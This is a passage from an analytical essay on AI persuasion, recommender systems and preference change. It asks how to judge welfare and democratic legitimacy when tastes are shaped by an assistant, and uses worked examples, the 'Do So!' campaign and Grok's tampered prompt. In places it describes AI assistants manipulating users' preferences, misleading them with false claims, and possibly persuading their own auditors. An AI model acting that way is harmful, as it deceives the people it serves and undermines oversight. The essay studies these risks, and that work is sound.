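Hayek's argument about novels refutes the claim that learned wants don't matter. Even if Maya learned to love gardens from her mother, giving them up was no less of a loss. But Hayek doesn't show that satisfying a new want makes up for having created it. Galbraith's modest conclusion still holds, and it applies to the company's ratings. The rise from 9 to 10 isn't evidence that the assistant helped Maya, because the assistant also changed how she scores flats. Neither argument explains why teaching a child to enjoy Jane Austen seems better than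 teaching Maya not to enjoy gardens.

Hayek's concession matters more if everyone relies on the same assistant, because rival sellers then have less influence and each person's friends have heard the same arguments. But nobody has yet shown that an AI company can determine what people want, and the hidden persuasion in the basic income experiment barely changed attitudes.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker applied their theory of stable tastes to advertising, Galbraith's own example. They thought advertising changes only what people believe about a product. In their model, people buy goods to produce something else they value, such as prestige from jewellery. Each unit of the good yields g(A) units of prestige, where A is the amount of advertising, so a unit of prestige costs p ÷ g(A) if the good costs p. If a $100 necklace brings 1 unit of prestige without advertising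 and 1.25 units with it, advertising lowers the price of prestige from $100 to $80, and people buy more necklaces although they value prestige exactly as before.

In the model, a buyer may believe the necklace will bring her 1.25 units of prestige when it will bring only 1. So even if Stigler and Becker are right that tastes never change, persuasion can make people worse off, and we have to decide whether to judge their purchases by what they expected to get or by what they actually got.

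### Informed and laundered preferences

An obvious remedy is to measure welfare by the preferences people would have if they were well informed. John Harsanyi took this approach in his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He used a person's "true" preferences, which are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was in a suitable state of mind for choosing. If the soil on the neighbours' plot is fine, an informed Ben would want the garden, so on this view the car park makes him worse off whatever he now thinks.

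Harsanyi also left out antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. Goodin (2010) points out in *Laundering preferences* that if we judge outcomes only by how well they satisfy wants, we can't distinguish the benefit a starving person gets from food from the benefit a sadist gets from indulging his sadism. He argues that excluding such preferences need not be paternalistic, because it can often bring out what people really want. That argument works for someone who is ashamed of his envy, but less well for a contented sadist. The reason for ignoring the sadist's preference seems to be that satisfying it is wrong, not that it would do him no good.

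Informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew everything, are hard to use because nobody can observe them. Whoever estimates them acquires some power over that person, and a company could estimate in its own favour. Knowledge can also change people. Someone who vividly understood what it is like to be a monk, a soldier and a concert pianist might no longer care about the things she cares about now, and it isn't clear why those new preferences should settle what is good for her today.

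This standard also does little to help Maya if the assistant told her only true things, such as that gardens have weeds and slugs. Some of her old enthusiasm might return if we told her everything the assistant left out, such as how many people find gardening restful. If it didn't, her informed preference would be for the flat she has.

### Where a preference came from

We could ask how Maya came to want what she does, rather than what she would want if she knew more. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it adjusts to what is available without the person realising it. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and with learning from experience which of two options one likes better.

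Adaptive preferences are a serious problem for measuring welfare by satisfaction. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people's preferences may adapt to constrained circumstances. A woman who has never been allowed to study may say she doesn't want to, and a survey would then record no loss.

One way to detect adaptation is to offer the missing option. If Maya were offered a garden flat at the same rent and wanted it at once, she had only resigned herself to living without a garden. But if the assistant had changed her tastes thoroughly, she would turn the flat down, so the test misses the deepest kind of adaptation.

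The philosopher John Christman proposed a different test in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she been paying attention. She must also be thinking reasonably clearly and not deceiving herself when she reflects on it. We could show Maya the conversations and tell her that changing her mind was easier for the assistant than continuing to look. If she were indignant, her new preference would fail the test. This test can explain the difference between novels and demons, because most adults who learned to love reading at school don't resent their teachers for it.

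But a preference can have a bad history and still be worth satisfying. Suppose a dishonest advertisement frightened a man into taking up running, and ten years later he loves it. He may resent the advertisement, but stopping him from running would not help him. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that a diagnosis of chronic illness can also change what someone values. Nobody would choose to have their values changed that way, but it would still be cruel to tell a patient who has come to love quiet afternoons that her enjoyment doesn't count. A preference's history seems to be better evidence of who is responsible for it than of whether satisfying it does someone good.

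### Preferences a person is glad to have

People also have preferences about their own preferences. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but does not want that desire to govern what he does. An account of welfare based on this idea gives more weight to desires that people endorse on reflection, so satisfying the addict's craving would add little to his welfare.

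This standard has the advantage of allowing some changes in preferences. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. But he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and he knows he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail. An assistant that made Giang slightly less serious would give him a preference he already wanted, whereas Maya never wished that she cared less about gardens.

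But by April she may well be glad that she does. An assistant that can talk her out of wanting a garden can also praise her for being so easy to please, until she takes pride in it. We could ask whether she endorses the pride, but the assistant could have encouraged that endorsement too. Each further level of reflection is open to the same influence. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms affect people's capacity to be their authentic selves. If so, a company that asks users whether they endorse its feed relies on judgment that the feed has helped shape.

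Being glad of a choice afterwards can be a poor guide to whether it was a good one, even when nobody has interfered with the person's preferences. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will bond with that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but few people would think this a good reason to conceive now.

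A person can also end up preferring whichever option she rejected. Cheragh could write the novel she has been planning, but writing it would raise her literary standards, so the finished book would disappoint her and she would wish she had not written it. If she never writes it, she will keep her present standards and regret not writing it.

We could count endorsement only when nobody has tampered with it. That would rule out Maya's pride, but we would again have to ask how the endorsement came about, and we would have to decide what counts as tampering before we could apply the test.

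### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew asks how someone should choose when she knows that her values have changed or will change, rather than which set of preferences is the true one. He answers that she should use her current beliefs and a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. In his project summary for the University of Bristol, he compares this to combining many climate scientists' judgments into one forecast of sea level.

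Suppose Maya knew in advance what the assistant would do to her tastes. Let w be the weight she gives to her old tastes, and 1 − w the weight she gives to her new ones. If she takes the garden flat, her tastes stay as they are, so it is worth 9. The cheaper flat is worth

4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w

With equal weights, the cheaper flat scores 7 against the garden's 9, so she should take the garden. The flat is better only if w is less than 1/6, which means giving her future tastes more than five times the weight of her present ones. Weighting both sets of tastes is better than comparing 10 with 9, because it also counts her present wish for a garden.

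The answer depends on the weights, and Pettigrew spends half his book on how to set them. It also depends on whether a 10 from the new Maya means as much as a 10 from the old one, the same problem that arose with Bob's scores.

Another problem is that the rule was made mainly for people deciding about their own lives. Aneri, one of Pettigrew's examples, is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She knows that police work would make her value conformity more, and that she might end up slightly better suited to it than she is to conservation now. She is entitled to take that future self into account. But when a company chooses how to change Maya, giving weight to her future self rewards the company for making that self as enthusiastic as possible. We could refuse to count selves that somebody else created without permission, but then the measure of welfare would again depend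 largely on how the preference was formed.

### Standards that look beyond preferences

All these standards start from what somebody wants or would want. A hedonist, who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, asks how Maya feels. If the scores reflect how much she enjoys living in each flat, she is better off without a garden, by 10 to 9. The hedonist doesn't care who changed her tastes or why. Hedonism avoids choosing between March and April, but it also implies that making people easy to please, which often costs less, is as good as giving them what they want.

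Other philosophers hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, usually including health, knowledge, friendship and some control over one's own life. This view most firmly protects people who have learned to be content with less, because the woman who has stopped wanting an education still lacks something good for her. But someone has to write the list, and people may reasonably object when others tell them what is good for them. The list also won't settle many ordinary choices. If Maya gets fresh air and company elsewhere, it may not matter much whether she has a garden or more money to spend.

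The economist Robert Sugden proposes that we stop asking which preferences are the right ones and instead judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they may turn out to want. On his view, a larger set of options is better even for someone whose preferences change or contradict one another. By this standard, Maya lost an opportunity if the assistant hid the garden flats from her, but she lost nothing if it showed her every flat and talked her out of the ones with gardens.

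That makes opportunity a good standard for judging hidden options and a weak one for judging persuasion. It also can't rank the two uses of the neighbours' plot, because each provides an opportunity that the other takes away.

### A campaign that does harm by old and new tastes

We don't always need to choose a standard. *Advertising and Welfare* (Dixit and Norman, 1978) showed that advertising can do more harm than good whether we judge it by the tastes people had before or the tastes it gave them.

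Suppose a monopolist spends $2 to make each unit of its product. Before it advertises, it can sell Q thousand units at a price of P dollars, where P = 10 − Q. Its profit in thousands of dollars is (10 − Q − 2) × Q, or 8Q − Q², which is greatest when Q is 4. The price is then $6 and the profit is $16,000.

Advertising makes people keener on the product, so the demand curve becomes P = 12 − Q. The firm's profit is now 10Q − Q², which is greatest when Q is 5. It raises the price to $7 and makes $25,000 before paying for the advertising. It would therefore spend up to $9,000 on the campaign.

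Society gains less than that, because the only real change is that people have another thousand units. By their new tastes, these are worth between $7 and $8 each, or $7.50 on average. They cost $2 each to make, so the gain is $5,500. By the old tastes, the same units are worth $5.50 on average, so the gain is $3,500.

Most of the difference between these gains and the firm's comes from the higher price. Customers now pay a dollar more for each of the 4,000 units they would have bought anyway, which transfers $4,000 from them to the firm without creating any value.

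| Cost of the campaign | Does it pay the firm? | Effect by new tastes | Effect by old tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $3,500 | Yes | Good | Good |
| $3,500 to $5,500 | Yes | Good | Bad |
| $5,500 to $9,000 | Yes | Bad | Bad |
| More than $9,000 | No | Bad | Bad |

We have to choose between old and new tastes only if the campaign costs between $3,500 and $5,500. If it costs $7,000, the firm will run it and society will be worse off by either standard. Dixit and Norman found a stronger case against advertising when they extended the analysis to markets with several firms.

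The result depends on using the same tastes to judge the situations before and after. Suppose we instead judge the old purchases by the old tastes and the new purchases by the new tastes, as the company did with Maya's ratings. The difference between what the product is worth to customers and what they pay then rises from $8,000 to $12,500. Adding the firm's $9,000 gives a total gain of $13,500, so the firm appears to advertise too little. Nearly all the extra benefit comes from customers valuing the units they were already buying more highly.

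It can be right to measure welfare by the tastes people have after advertising. Some people may enjoy a famous brand more because it is famous, so they gain something from the advertising. If people only learn from the advertising that a product exists, their tastes haven't changed, and the pleasure of new customers clearly counts. But if the advertising makes people feel that they can't do without the product, we would be treating a stronger craving as a benefit. The result also depends on advertising raising the price, which it doesn't always do.

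Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, found that the argument has a gap when there is more than one customer. Suppose a product costs $2 to make and has only two potential customers, Farid and Grace. Before the advertising, it is worth $8 to Farid and $4 to Grace, so the firm does best by charging $8 and selling only to Farid. Afterwards, it is worth $9 to Farid and $12 to Grace, so the firm charges $9 and sells to both, and its profit rises from $6 to $14.

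Dixit and Norman's method assumes that the unit sold before the advertising went to the customer who values it most by the new tastes. It would therefore value the extra unit at $9 and put society's gain at $7, which is less than the firm's gain of $8. But Farid had the first unit, and the extra one goes to Grace, who now values it at $12, so society's gain by the new tastes is $10. Any campaign that is profitable for the firm is therefore good by the new tastes. By the old tastes, the gain is still only $2, so the two standards can disagree over a much wider range of costs.

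The example of the $7,000 campaign still holds despite Shapiro's objection if the customers are similar enough to treat as one person. But the objection means we can't assume the standards agree until we know who buys the extra goods and how advertising has changed what those people want.

### What a recommendation is supposed to achieve

Companies that run recommender systems usually defend them as giving people what they want. Khosrowi and Beck's *Like It or Not* (2026) argues that this defence treats satisfied preferences as the measure of welfare without a coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related. In practice, the evidence that preferences are satisfied is mostly what users do. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design* traces measures such as daily users, viewing time and swipes to the economic idea that people's choices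 reveal what is good for them.

Much of the research on these systems relies on the same idea. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that researchers mainly judge recommendations by clicks and similar behaviour, which can't show how confident people are in their decisions. It also cites Wagner and colleagues, who argue that algorithms reshape what they are supposed to measure. Once Carla has spent a month watching quarrels about parking, her next click is partly a result of the earlier recommendations.

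Galbraith imagined a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town's doctor is knocking people over with his car to keep the beds full. An observer who counted only patients would think the hospital was meeting a growing need. Similarly, someone who looks only at viewing time can't tell whether a feed is satisfying people's interests or creating a need for itself.

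Dixit and Norman's method suggests a better test. A company could ask new users what they want from a feed, ask them again three months later, and use both sets of answers to judge what it had shown them. If a new version of the feed does worse than the old one by both sets, the company could reject it without deciding which answers to trust, even if people watch for longer. Most feeds are free, but part of the harm might come from the equivalent of a higher price, because a company with more devoted viewers can show them more advertisements between videos they would have watched anyway.

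Asking people about recommendations measures their welfare better than counting clicks, but the answers still need interpreting. Griffith, in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, describes a proposal from the research organisation Forethought to build systems that aim for "long-term user endorsement", using interviews and questions about past recommendations. This would catch many recommendations that people regret, but not those that the system had persuaded them to stop regretting. Griffith thinks that incentives are a harder problem than technology. A recommender he built for a job site worked well with old methods because everyone who made money from it also wanted users to find the right job.

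Li describes a related idea from Edelman and colleagues that AI systems should record the reasons behind a value as well as the value itself. If Maya had said she no longer wanted a garden because the upkeep would cost $300 a month, somebody could have checked the figure. Recording reasons is less useful when the assistant has changed what she enjoys.

Combining many users' answers with a voting rule doesn't settle which preferences to count, because designers must first decide whether to ask people before or after the feed has influenced them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that such methods still leave designers with important moral decisions, and that people may misstate their preferences to get better recommendations.

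### When the standards agree

The choice of standard matters most in the cases of Ben and Carla. The table is based on the assumption that the soil is good, the assistant was wrong about it, and Carla has learned nothing false.

| Standard | Better use of the plot for Ben | Better use of the plot for Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Preference in March | Garden | Garden |
| Preference in April | Car park | Car park |
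| Informed preference | Garden | Probably car park |
| Preference with an acceptable history | Garden, if he objects to having been misled | Depends on whether she objects |
| Endorsement in April | Car park, until he learns the truth | Car park |
| Weighted selves, with true beliefs | Garden | Depends on the weights |
| Pleasure | Probably garden | Probably car park |
| Objective goods | Probably garden | Unclear |
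| Opportunity | Unclear | Unclear |

Ben chose the car park only because of a mistake, and most of the standards favour the garden for him. The two that favour the car park do so only because he hasn't discovered his mistake. Much political persuasion by AI may also work through false beliefs. When influence works this way, we can often say that someone is worse off without settling which theory of welfare is right.

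Carla's case is harder because there is no mistake to correct. The answer also depends on why we are asking. If her neighbours want to know what would be good for her from now on, her April preference deserves a lot of weight, since a garden would satisfy only a preference she no longer has. But if the company claims to have benefited her, it can't use her April preference as proof, because it produced that preference for its own purposes.

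How long Carla's new preference lasts also matters. In the contests with human persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months. Nobody knows whether a new concern for parking would fade as quickly, but a car park may last for twenty years. If Carla cares about gardens again within months, she will spend almost all of that time living next to something she doesn't want, and even her later preferences will favour the garden.

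## How an electorate can be manipulated when few voters are

Whether Carla is better off depends on what happened to her own preferences. The result of a vote depends on who turns up as well as on what voters prefer, so a campaign can change the result without changing which side anyone prefers.

Suppose 100,000 people support the Blue party and 100,000 support the Green party. Normally 70% of each group votes, and the parties tie at 70,000 votes each. Then a campaign tells everyone that voting is a waste of time. Turnout falls by 10 points among Blue supporters but by only 1 point among Green supporters. Blue gets 60,000 votes and Green gets 69,000, so Green wins by 9,000, although everyone prefers the same party as before. Only 11,000 of the 200,000 people, or 5.5%, stopped voting. The campaign didn't need to know who they were, only that more Blue supporters than Green supporters would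 stay home.

### The "Do So!" campaign

A British election consultancy called SCL tried something similar in Trinidad and Tobago in 2010. Voters of African descent there tend to support the People's National Movement, which was then in government, while voters of Indian descent tend to support the United National Congress. Neither group is a majority. During the campaign, a pensioner named Percy Villafana crossed his arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property. SCL made the crossed arms the emblem of a youth movement against voting, with the slogan "Do So!", and spread the message through graffiti, billboards and music videos.

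Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, quote a sales presentation by Alexander Nix, who later ran SCL's offshoot Cambridge Analytica. Nix said the firm had expected young people of African descent to stay at home, and young people of Indian descent to enjoy the campaign just as much but vote because their parents told them to. He claimed turnout among 18- to 35-year-olds differed by about 40%, and that this swung the election by about 6%.

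These figures are the firm's own, and Nix was using them to win customers. The election results also cast doubt on whether the campaign was decisive. Overall turnout rose from 66% to 70%. The opposition coalition won about 60% of the vote and the governing party 40%, too wide a gap for a 6-point swing to explain. The two largest opposition parties had won 53% between them in 2007 but lost because they ran separately, and in 2010 they ran together. The campaign might still have tipped a few close seats, but nobody has measured its effect.

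There is better evidence of what SCL intended, though its staff dispute it. Nix later said that the campaign was a protest against corruption and that Cambridge Analytica had never suppressed votes. Sven Hughes, who designed the campaign for SCL, denied targeting voters by race and said that Nix had no part in devising it when Delić and Bassant interviewed him for *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed “Election Engineering” Campaign in Trinidad*. But Delić and Bassant also obtained a polling report in which SCL told the United National Congress that the campaign focused on Afro-Trinidadian voters. Emails show that a lawyer for Jack Warner, one of the party's politicians, sent SCL a list of marginal constituencies and arranged a payment of $62,000.

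### What makes manipulation emergent

Pham and colleagues call this emergent manipulation, meaning manipulation of a group that cannot be reduced to the manipulation of its members. They start from Klenk's idea that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. On their version, someone aims to manipulate a group when he uses a tactic to make it do something and disregards whether the tactic reveals any reason for the group to do it. Emergent manipulation has three further features:

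- **It is holistic.** A full account of what happened to each member would leave something out.
- **It is multiply realisable.** It doesn't depend on particular people, since any 10,000 of the Blue supporters would do.
- **It works through powers that only groups have.** A single voter can stay at home, but only a large group can lose an election by doing so.

Pham and colleagues describe two types of manipulation. Stochastic manipulation reaches a great many people in the expectation of changing what a few of them do, which is enough for it to succeed. It works best when the message appeals to people who already half agree. Fragmented manipulation hides the source of its message. People hear it from someone they trust, who may not know where it came from, and it seems to be part of a genuine movement.

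"Do So!" combined the two, as did the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency before the 2016 American election. The agency set up fake American groups with names such as "Blacktivist" and "Stop All Immigrants" and used them to spread divisive posts among people with opposing views. About 126 million people saw its material on Facebook. Pham and colleagues doubt that it seriously impaired many viewers' judgment, and they accept that nobody knows how much it affected the election.

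### Who is manipulated, the group or its members?

One could object that only individuals can be manipulated, because a group has no mind to bypass. On this view, "manipulating the electorate" is just shorthand for manipulating some of the 11,000 new abstainers. If the campaign manipulated none of them, it was merely clever politics.

Christiano's impersonal kind of manipulation, described earlier, still affects individuals, so it isn't enough to reply that nobody can name them. A factory that pollutes a river may likewise make a few townspeople ill without anyone knowing which ones.

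Pham and colleagues have a better argument. If everything the campaign says about corruption is true, a young person who abstains in disgust may have reasoned well and may stand by her decision for life. But they argue that young voters as a group could not accept the result in the same way, because the campaign ignored their interest in voting.

This argument leaves out the young woman's probable belief that her protest favours no party. If she learned that an ally of one party had paid for the campaign because people like her would stay at home, she might vote. If so, the campaign misled her as an individual about what abstaining would achieve. Klenk's account also seems to apply to her directly, since the firm was as indifferent to her reasons as to the group's.

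The case that a group has been manipulated is stronger when a message is true of each member but false of the group as a whole. "Your vote won't change the result" is almost always true of one Blue supporter, but if 10,000 Blue supporters stay home because of it, Blue loses the election. Each reader would be right about her own vote even if every poster named the campaign's sponsor. Pham and colleagues give a related example in which everyone in a town wants a new clinic, but vague rumours of free riders make each person doubt that the others will contribute. Each then has good reason not to contribute, and the clinic is never built.

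Not every campaign against voting works like this, and "Do So!" probably worked because of what it hid from individuals. But the possibility matters when testing AI systems, because if an assistant accurately told every user how little a single vote counts, a tester who read the conversations one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Why a leader might want a divided public

"Do So!" aimed to win a single election. A leader who expects to govern for years also needs support for decisions that she can't yet foresee. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models what such a leader would do if AI made persuasion cheap:

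1. In each period there are two possible policies, and events determine which one the leader wants.
2. She can adopt it only if at least half the public supports it.
3. She can first pay to change the level of support. A shift twice as large costs more than twice as much.
4. Opinion then stays where she left it until the next period.

For example, suppose the leader gains 16 if she gets the policy she wants and loses x²/25 if she shifts support by x points. Today 80% of the public supports the policy she wants, but there is an even chance that she will want the other one tomorrow.

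If she leaves opinion alone, she gains 16 today. To get the other policy tomorrow, she would have to shift 30 points of support, which would cost 30²/25 = 36, so she wouldn't try. Her expected gain tomorrow is therefore half of 16, or 8, and her expected total is 24.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost to a quarter, or x²/100. She can pay 10²/100 = 1 to lower support from 80% to 70% today. If she needs the other policy tomorrow, the remaining 20 points will cost 4. Her expected total is 16 − 1 + ½ × 16 + ½ × (16 − 4) = 29.

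| Support the leader chooses today | Total if persuasion is expensive | Total if persuasion is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 24 | 27.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 29 |
| 50% | −4 | 23 |

When persuasion is expensive, a leader without rivals does best to leave public opinion alone. When it is cheap, she pays to weaken support for a policy she wants, because the majority view is easier to reverse later if the public is divided. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". He proves that such a leader either leaves opinion where it is or moves it towards an even split, and that once opinion is evenly split, it stays that way.

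Cheaper persuasion doesn't always make the leader shift opinion further. If support had started at 65%, her best choice would have been 60% at either cost, because lower costs also make it cheaper to win people over tomorrow. Kunievsky's proof that lower costs speed up the move omits this effect because it holds the value of tomorrow's starting point fixed. But in his computer solution of the full model, cheaper persuasion made the leader intervene across a much wider range of starting opinions, as in the example.

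### Why rivals may prefer opinion that is hard to shift

Kunievsky then adds a second leader, who always wants the opposite policy, and has the two take turns in office. Suppose persuasion is expensive again and 65% of the public supports what today's leader wants. If she does nothing, her rival can bring support down to 50% tomorrow at a cost of 15²/25 = 9. His policy is worth 16 to him, so he will lower support whenever he needs to, and she will get nothing.

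If she raises support to 70%, overturning that majority would cost him 16, so he has no reason to try. Today's policy stays in place, and there is an even chance that she will still want it tomorrow. Her expected total is 16 − 1 + 8 = 23, compared with 16 for doing nothing. Without a rival she would have lowered support to 60%, so rivalry leads her to push the public towards agreement instead.

This protection disappears if persuasion becomes cheap enough. At a quarter of the price, she needs 90% support to be safe. At an eighth, no majority is safe, because her rival could turn even a unanimous public for 50²/200 = 12.5. In Kunievsky's computer solutions for the long run, rivals may likewise keep the public united when persuasion is expensive, but they too drift towards an even split when it is very cheap.

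These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, most importantly that the leader doesn't know what she will want next. A company that will always want car parks gains nothing by dividing people who already agree with it. The model also assumes that a majority of one vote is as good as a landslide and that the leader can set the level of support exactly. If she couldn't trust her polls, she would want some margin for error.

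In Kunievsky's model, opinion stays where the last persuader left it, but most of the measured effect of a conversation with AI faded within months, so a real leader would have to keep persuading people. The model also assumes that rivals alternate in office whatever the public thinks of them, and that only the one in office can persuade anyone. It leaves out the harms of division, such as political violence, which might give a leader reason to avoid dividing the public.

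"Polarised" here means only that the public is close to evenly split between two policies. People could be split this way and still be friendly. Cheap persuasion can also reduce division, as when Walter used a chatbot to bring liberals and conservatives closer together on aid to Ukraine. The model gives a reason why some leaders might want a divided public, but no evidence that any have acted on it.

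### Whether competing persuaders cancel out

In a real campaign, both sides try to persuade people at the same time, and their efforts can cancel out in the result while still lowering turnout. Suppose Blue's allies answer the first campaign with one of their own, which raises abstention by 10 points among Green supporters and 1 point among Blue supporters. Each party now gets 59,000 votes, so the tie is back, but 22,000 fewer people have voted.

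Persuasion by opposing sides is less likely to cancel out if one side has a better AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that success in elections, fundraising and lawmaking depends on being more persuasive than the competition. If opposing effects simply subtracted, a campaign using AI would keep its lead over human persuaders among people who heard from both. But each participant in the study's contests heard from only one persuader, so we don't know whether opposing effects subtract this way.

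Good persuasive models may not stay scarce, since extra training can make even a model small enough to run on a laptop competitive. It is much harder to match the large audience of an assistant that people already rely on for other things.

Assistants from competing companies might offset one another if they leaned in opposite directions. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the research studio Convovo made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

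Even if users did get such answers, the effects would cancel out only if similar numbers of persuadable people used each assistant. If conservatives mostly chose Grok and liberals mostly chose ChatGPT, each group would hear its own side.

Models may show much less bias when they answer ordinary requests than when they are forced to choose. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models tended towards the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. This eases the concern that assistants favour a particular party. But if most assistants shared a lean, even one towards the centre, competition would not correct it and their effects would add up.

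### One company and one instruction

A single company's AI assistant can quickly change what it tells people. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The behaviour stopped within hours, and many of the replies were deleted.

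Grok's developer, xAI, said that an employee had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, the standing instructions Grok follows when it answers people on the social network X. The company said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial ...* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed its staff in February 2025, after someone instructed Grok to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. IT-Online reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could check every change.

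Whoever made the change could reach Grok's users on X without persuading or hiring anyone else. But nobody measured whether the instruction changed any opinions, and it was so clumsy that people noticed it at once, so the episode isn't evidence that such an instruction works.

Velez and colleagues begin their report on hidden persuasion with this episode. They chose basic income as their topic partly because AI companies have a plausible interest in it, as a response to job losses their products might cause. Hidden persuasion had little effect in their experiment, so they conclude that a company would have to argue openly to move opinion much, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

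That is a good reason to doubt that a company could secretly change a whole country's preferences. But stochastic manipulation needs to change only a few people's preferences, so even an effect as small as the one in the experiment might be enough.

### Changing a society's values before an AI collects them

Some researchers want to guide AI systems by society's combined values, so that designers don't impose their own. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that anyone who wants to influence such a system could manipulate the society instead. He uses "manipulation" broadly, for any action that changes the combined values to suit whoever takes it. The table gives his examples for the three decisions such a system requires.

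| Decision | Manipulating the system's design | Manipulating the society |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values count | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| How to measure values | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| How to combine values | Group people to favour one side | No example |

If a system follows the values of everyone alive, you could change its goals by killing the people who disagree with you, and its rules would not count against this. Persuasion by AI is a far milder way to get a similar result. If the neighbours' assistant surveyed them in April to learn how people like to use spare land, it would find four out of five in favour of a car park, and later versions would promote car parks because this one had already done so.

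Baum notes that few systems of this kind exist, mostly for research. The few people who build or check them may be easier to influence than the public. Baum lists tricking designers among the risks, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with harmful goals might persuade the people who audit it.

Designers need a standard for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable. They can't forbid everything that changes people's values, because teaching ethics does that too. Baum argues that they can't get this standard from society's combined values, because the standard helps determine what those values are. If designers asked the neighbours in April whether the assistant's influence had been acceptable, Ben and Carla might well say yes. If they used only the answers from March, they would exclude the assistant's influence along with anything the neighbours had learned since. Designers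 could instead choose the system's values themselves, but that would impose their own values on everyone else, which many of them wanted to avoid.

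## What can justify collective decisions when preferences can be manipulated

If the neighbours' vote was legitimate, Ana has a reason to accept the car park even though she thinks it is the wrong choice. She might argue that she has no such reason:

1. A collective decision binds people because it follows what they want.
2. Whoever controls a sufficiently persuasive AI can determine what they want.
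3. The decision then follows the will of whoever controls the AI.
4. So it does not bind them.

Ana's argument has a gap, because even if the company determined what Ben and Carla want, they do now want the car park, so the decision follows their will as well as the company's. To reach her conclusion, Ana has to say that only wants that are people's own can make a decision binding, and that the wants the company produced are not Ben's and Carla's own. She then needs a test of when a preference is someone's own, and the tests considered earlier all had trouble with Carla's case.

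### Other reasons to accept a vote

Many philosophers would reject Ana's starting point, that decisions bind people because they follow what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes a dispute over whether legitimacy depends only on how people make a decision or also on what the decision achieves. Three well-known theories would give Ana a reason to accept the result whether or not it satisfies anyone's wants.

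The first justification, from Christiano, is that people should have equal shares of effective power over the society they live in. The neighbours disagree and have only one plot, so if Ana overrode the other four, she would be giving her judgment more weight than theirs. Manipulation threatens this justification by giving the company power that nobody voted for it to have. It also makes votes less useful to the people who cast them. Christiano compares having a vote without political knowledge to having a car without knowing how to use it or where to go. Ben had one vote, like everyone else, but he voted against a garden that he would have wanted if he had known the soil was good.

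Other philosophers base legitimacy on public reasoning. Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes Joshua Cohen's ideal of a society that justifies its terms through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) summarises Jürgen Habermas's account of a process with two tracks. People discover problems and work out reasons for and against possible solutions in cafés, associations and newspapers. Parliaments and courts then turn public opinion into binding decisions, which they have to justify to citizens. On this view, Ana should accept the car park if the others gave reasons that she had a chance to examine and answer.

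Manipulation can undermine public reasoning even when it changes few votes. Ben heard the claim about the soil in a private conversation. If he had repeated it at a meeting, Ana could have brought a soil test. An assistant that privately gives each voter a different reason can build a majority without anyone having to defend those reasons in public.

Suspicion of manipulation also damages public debate. Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, imagine that some citizens might be Cylons, the robots in a television series that look like people and that a central controller can reprogram. Even without knowing how many there were, people would find it hard to debate in good faith. Likewise, if Ana thinks her neighbours are only repeating what the company told them, she may stop arguing with them, even if she overestimates its influence.

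Real discussions never match this theory's ideal. Cohen says that his model and Habermas's both assume away inequalities of power (quoted in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*, 2009). The models describe a legitimate decision among equals, but not how far a real decision can fall short of this standard before Ana may reject it.

A third theory is that people should accept majority decisions because majorities tend to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet made the classic argument for this in the eighteenth century. Suppose a question has a right answer, each of 1,001 voters has a 60% chance of finding it, and they make up their minds independently. The majority is then almost certain to be right, because it is very unlikely that more than half of the voters will be wrong.

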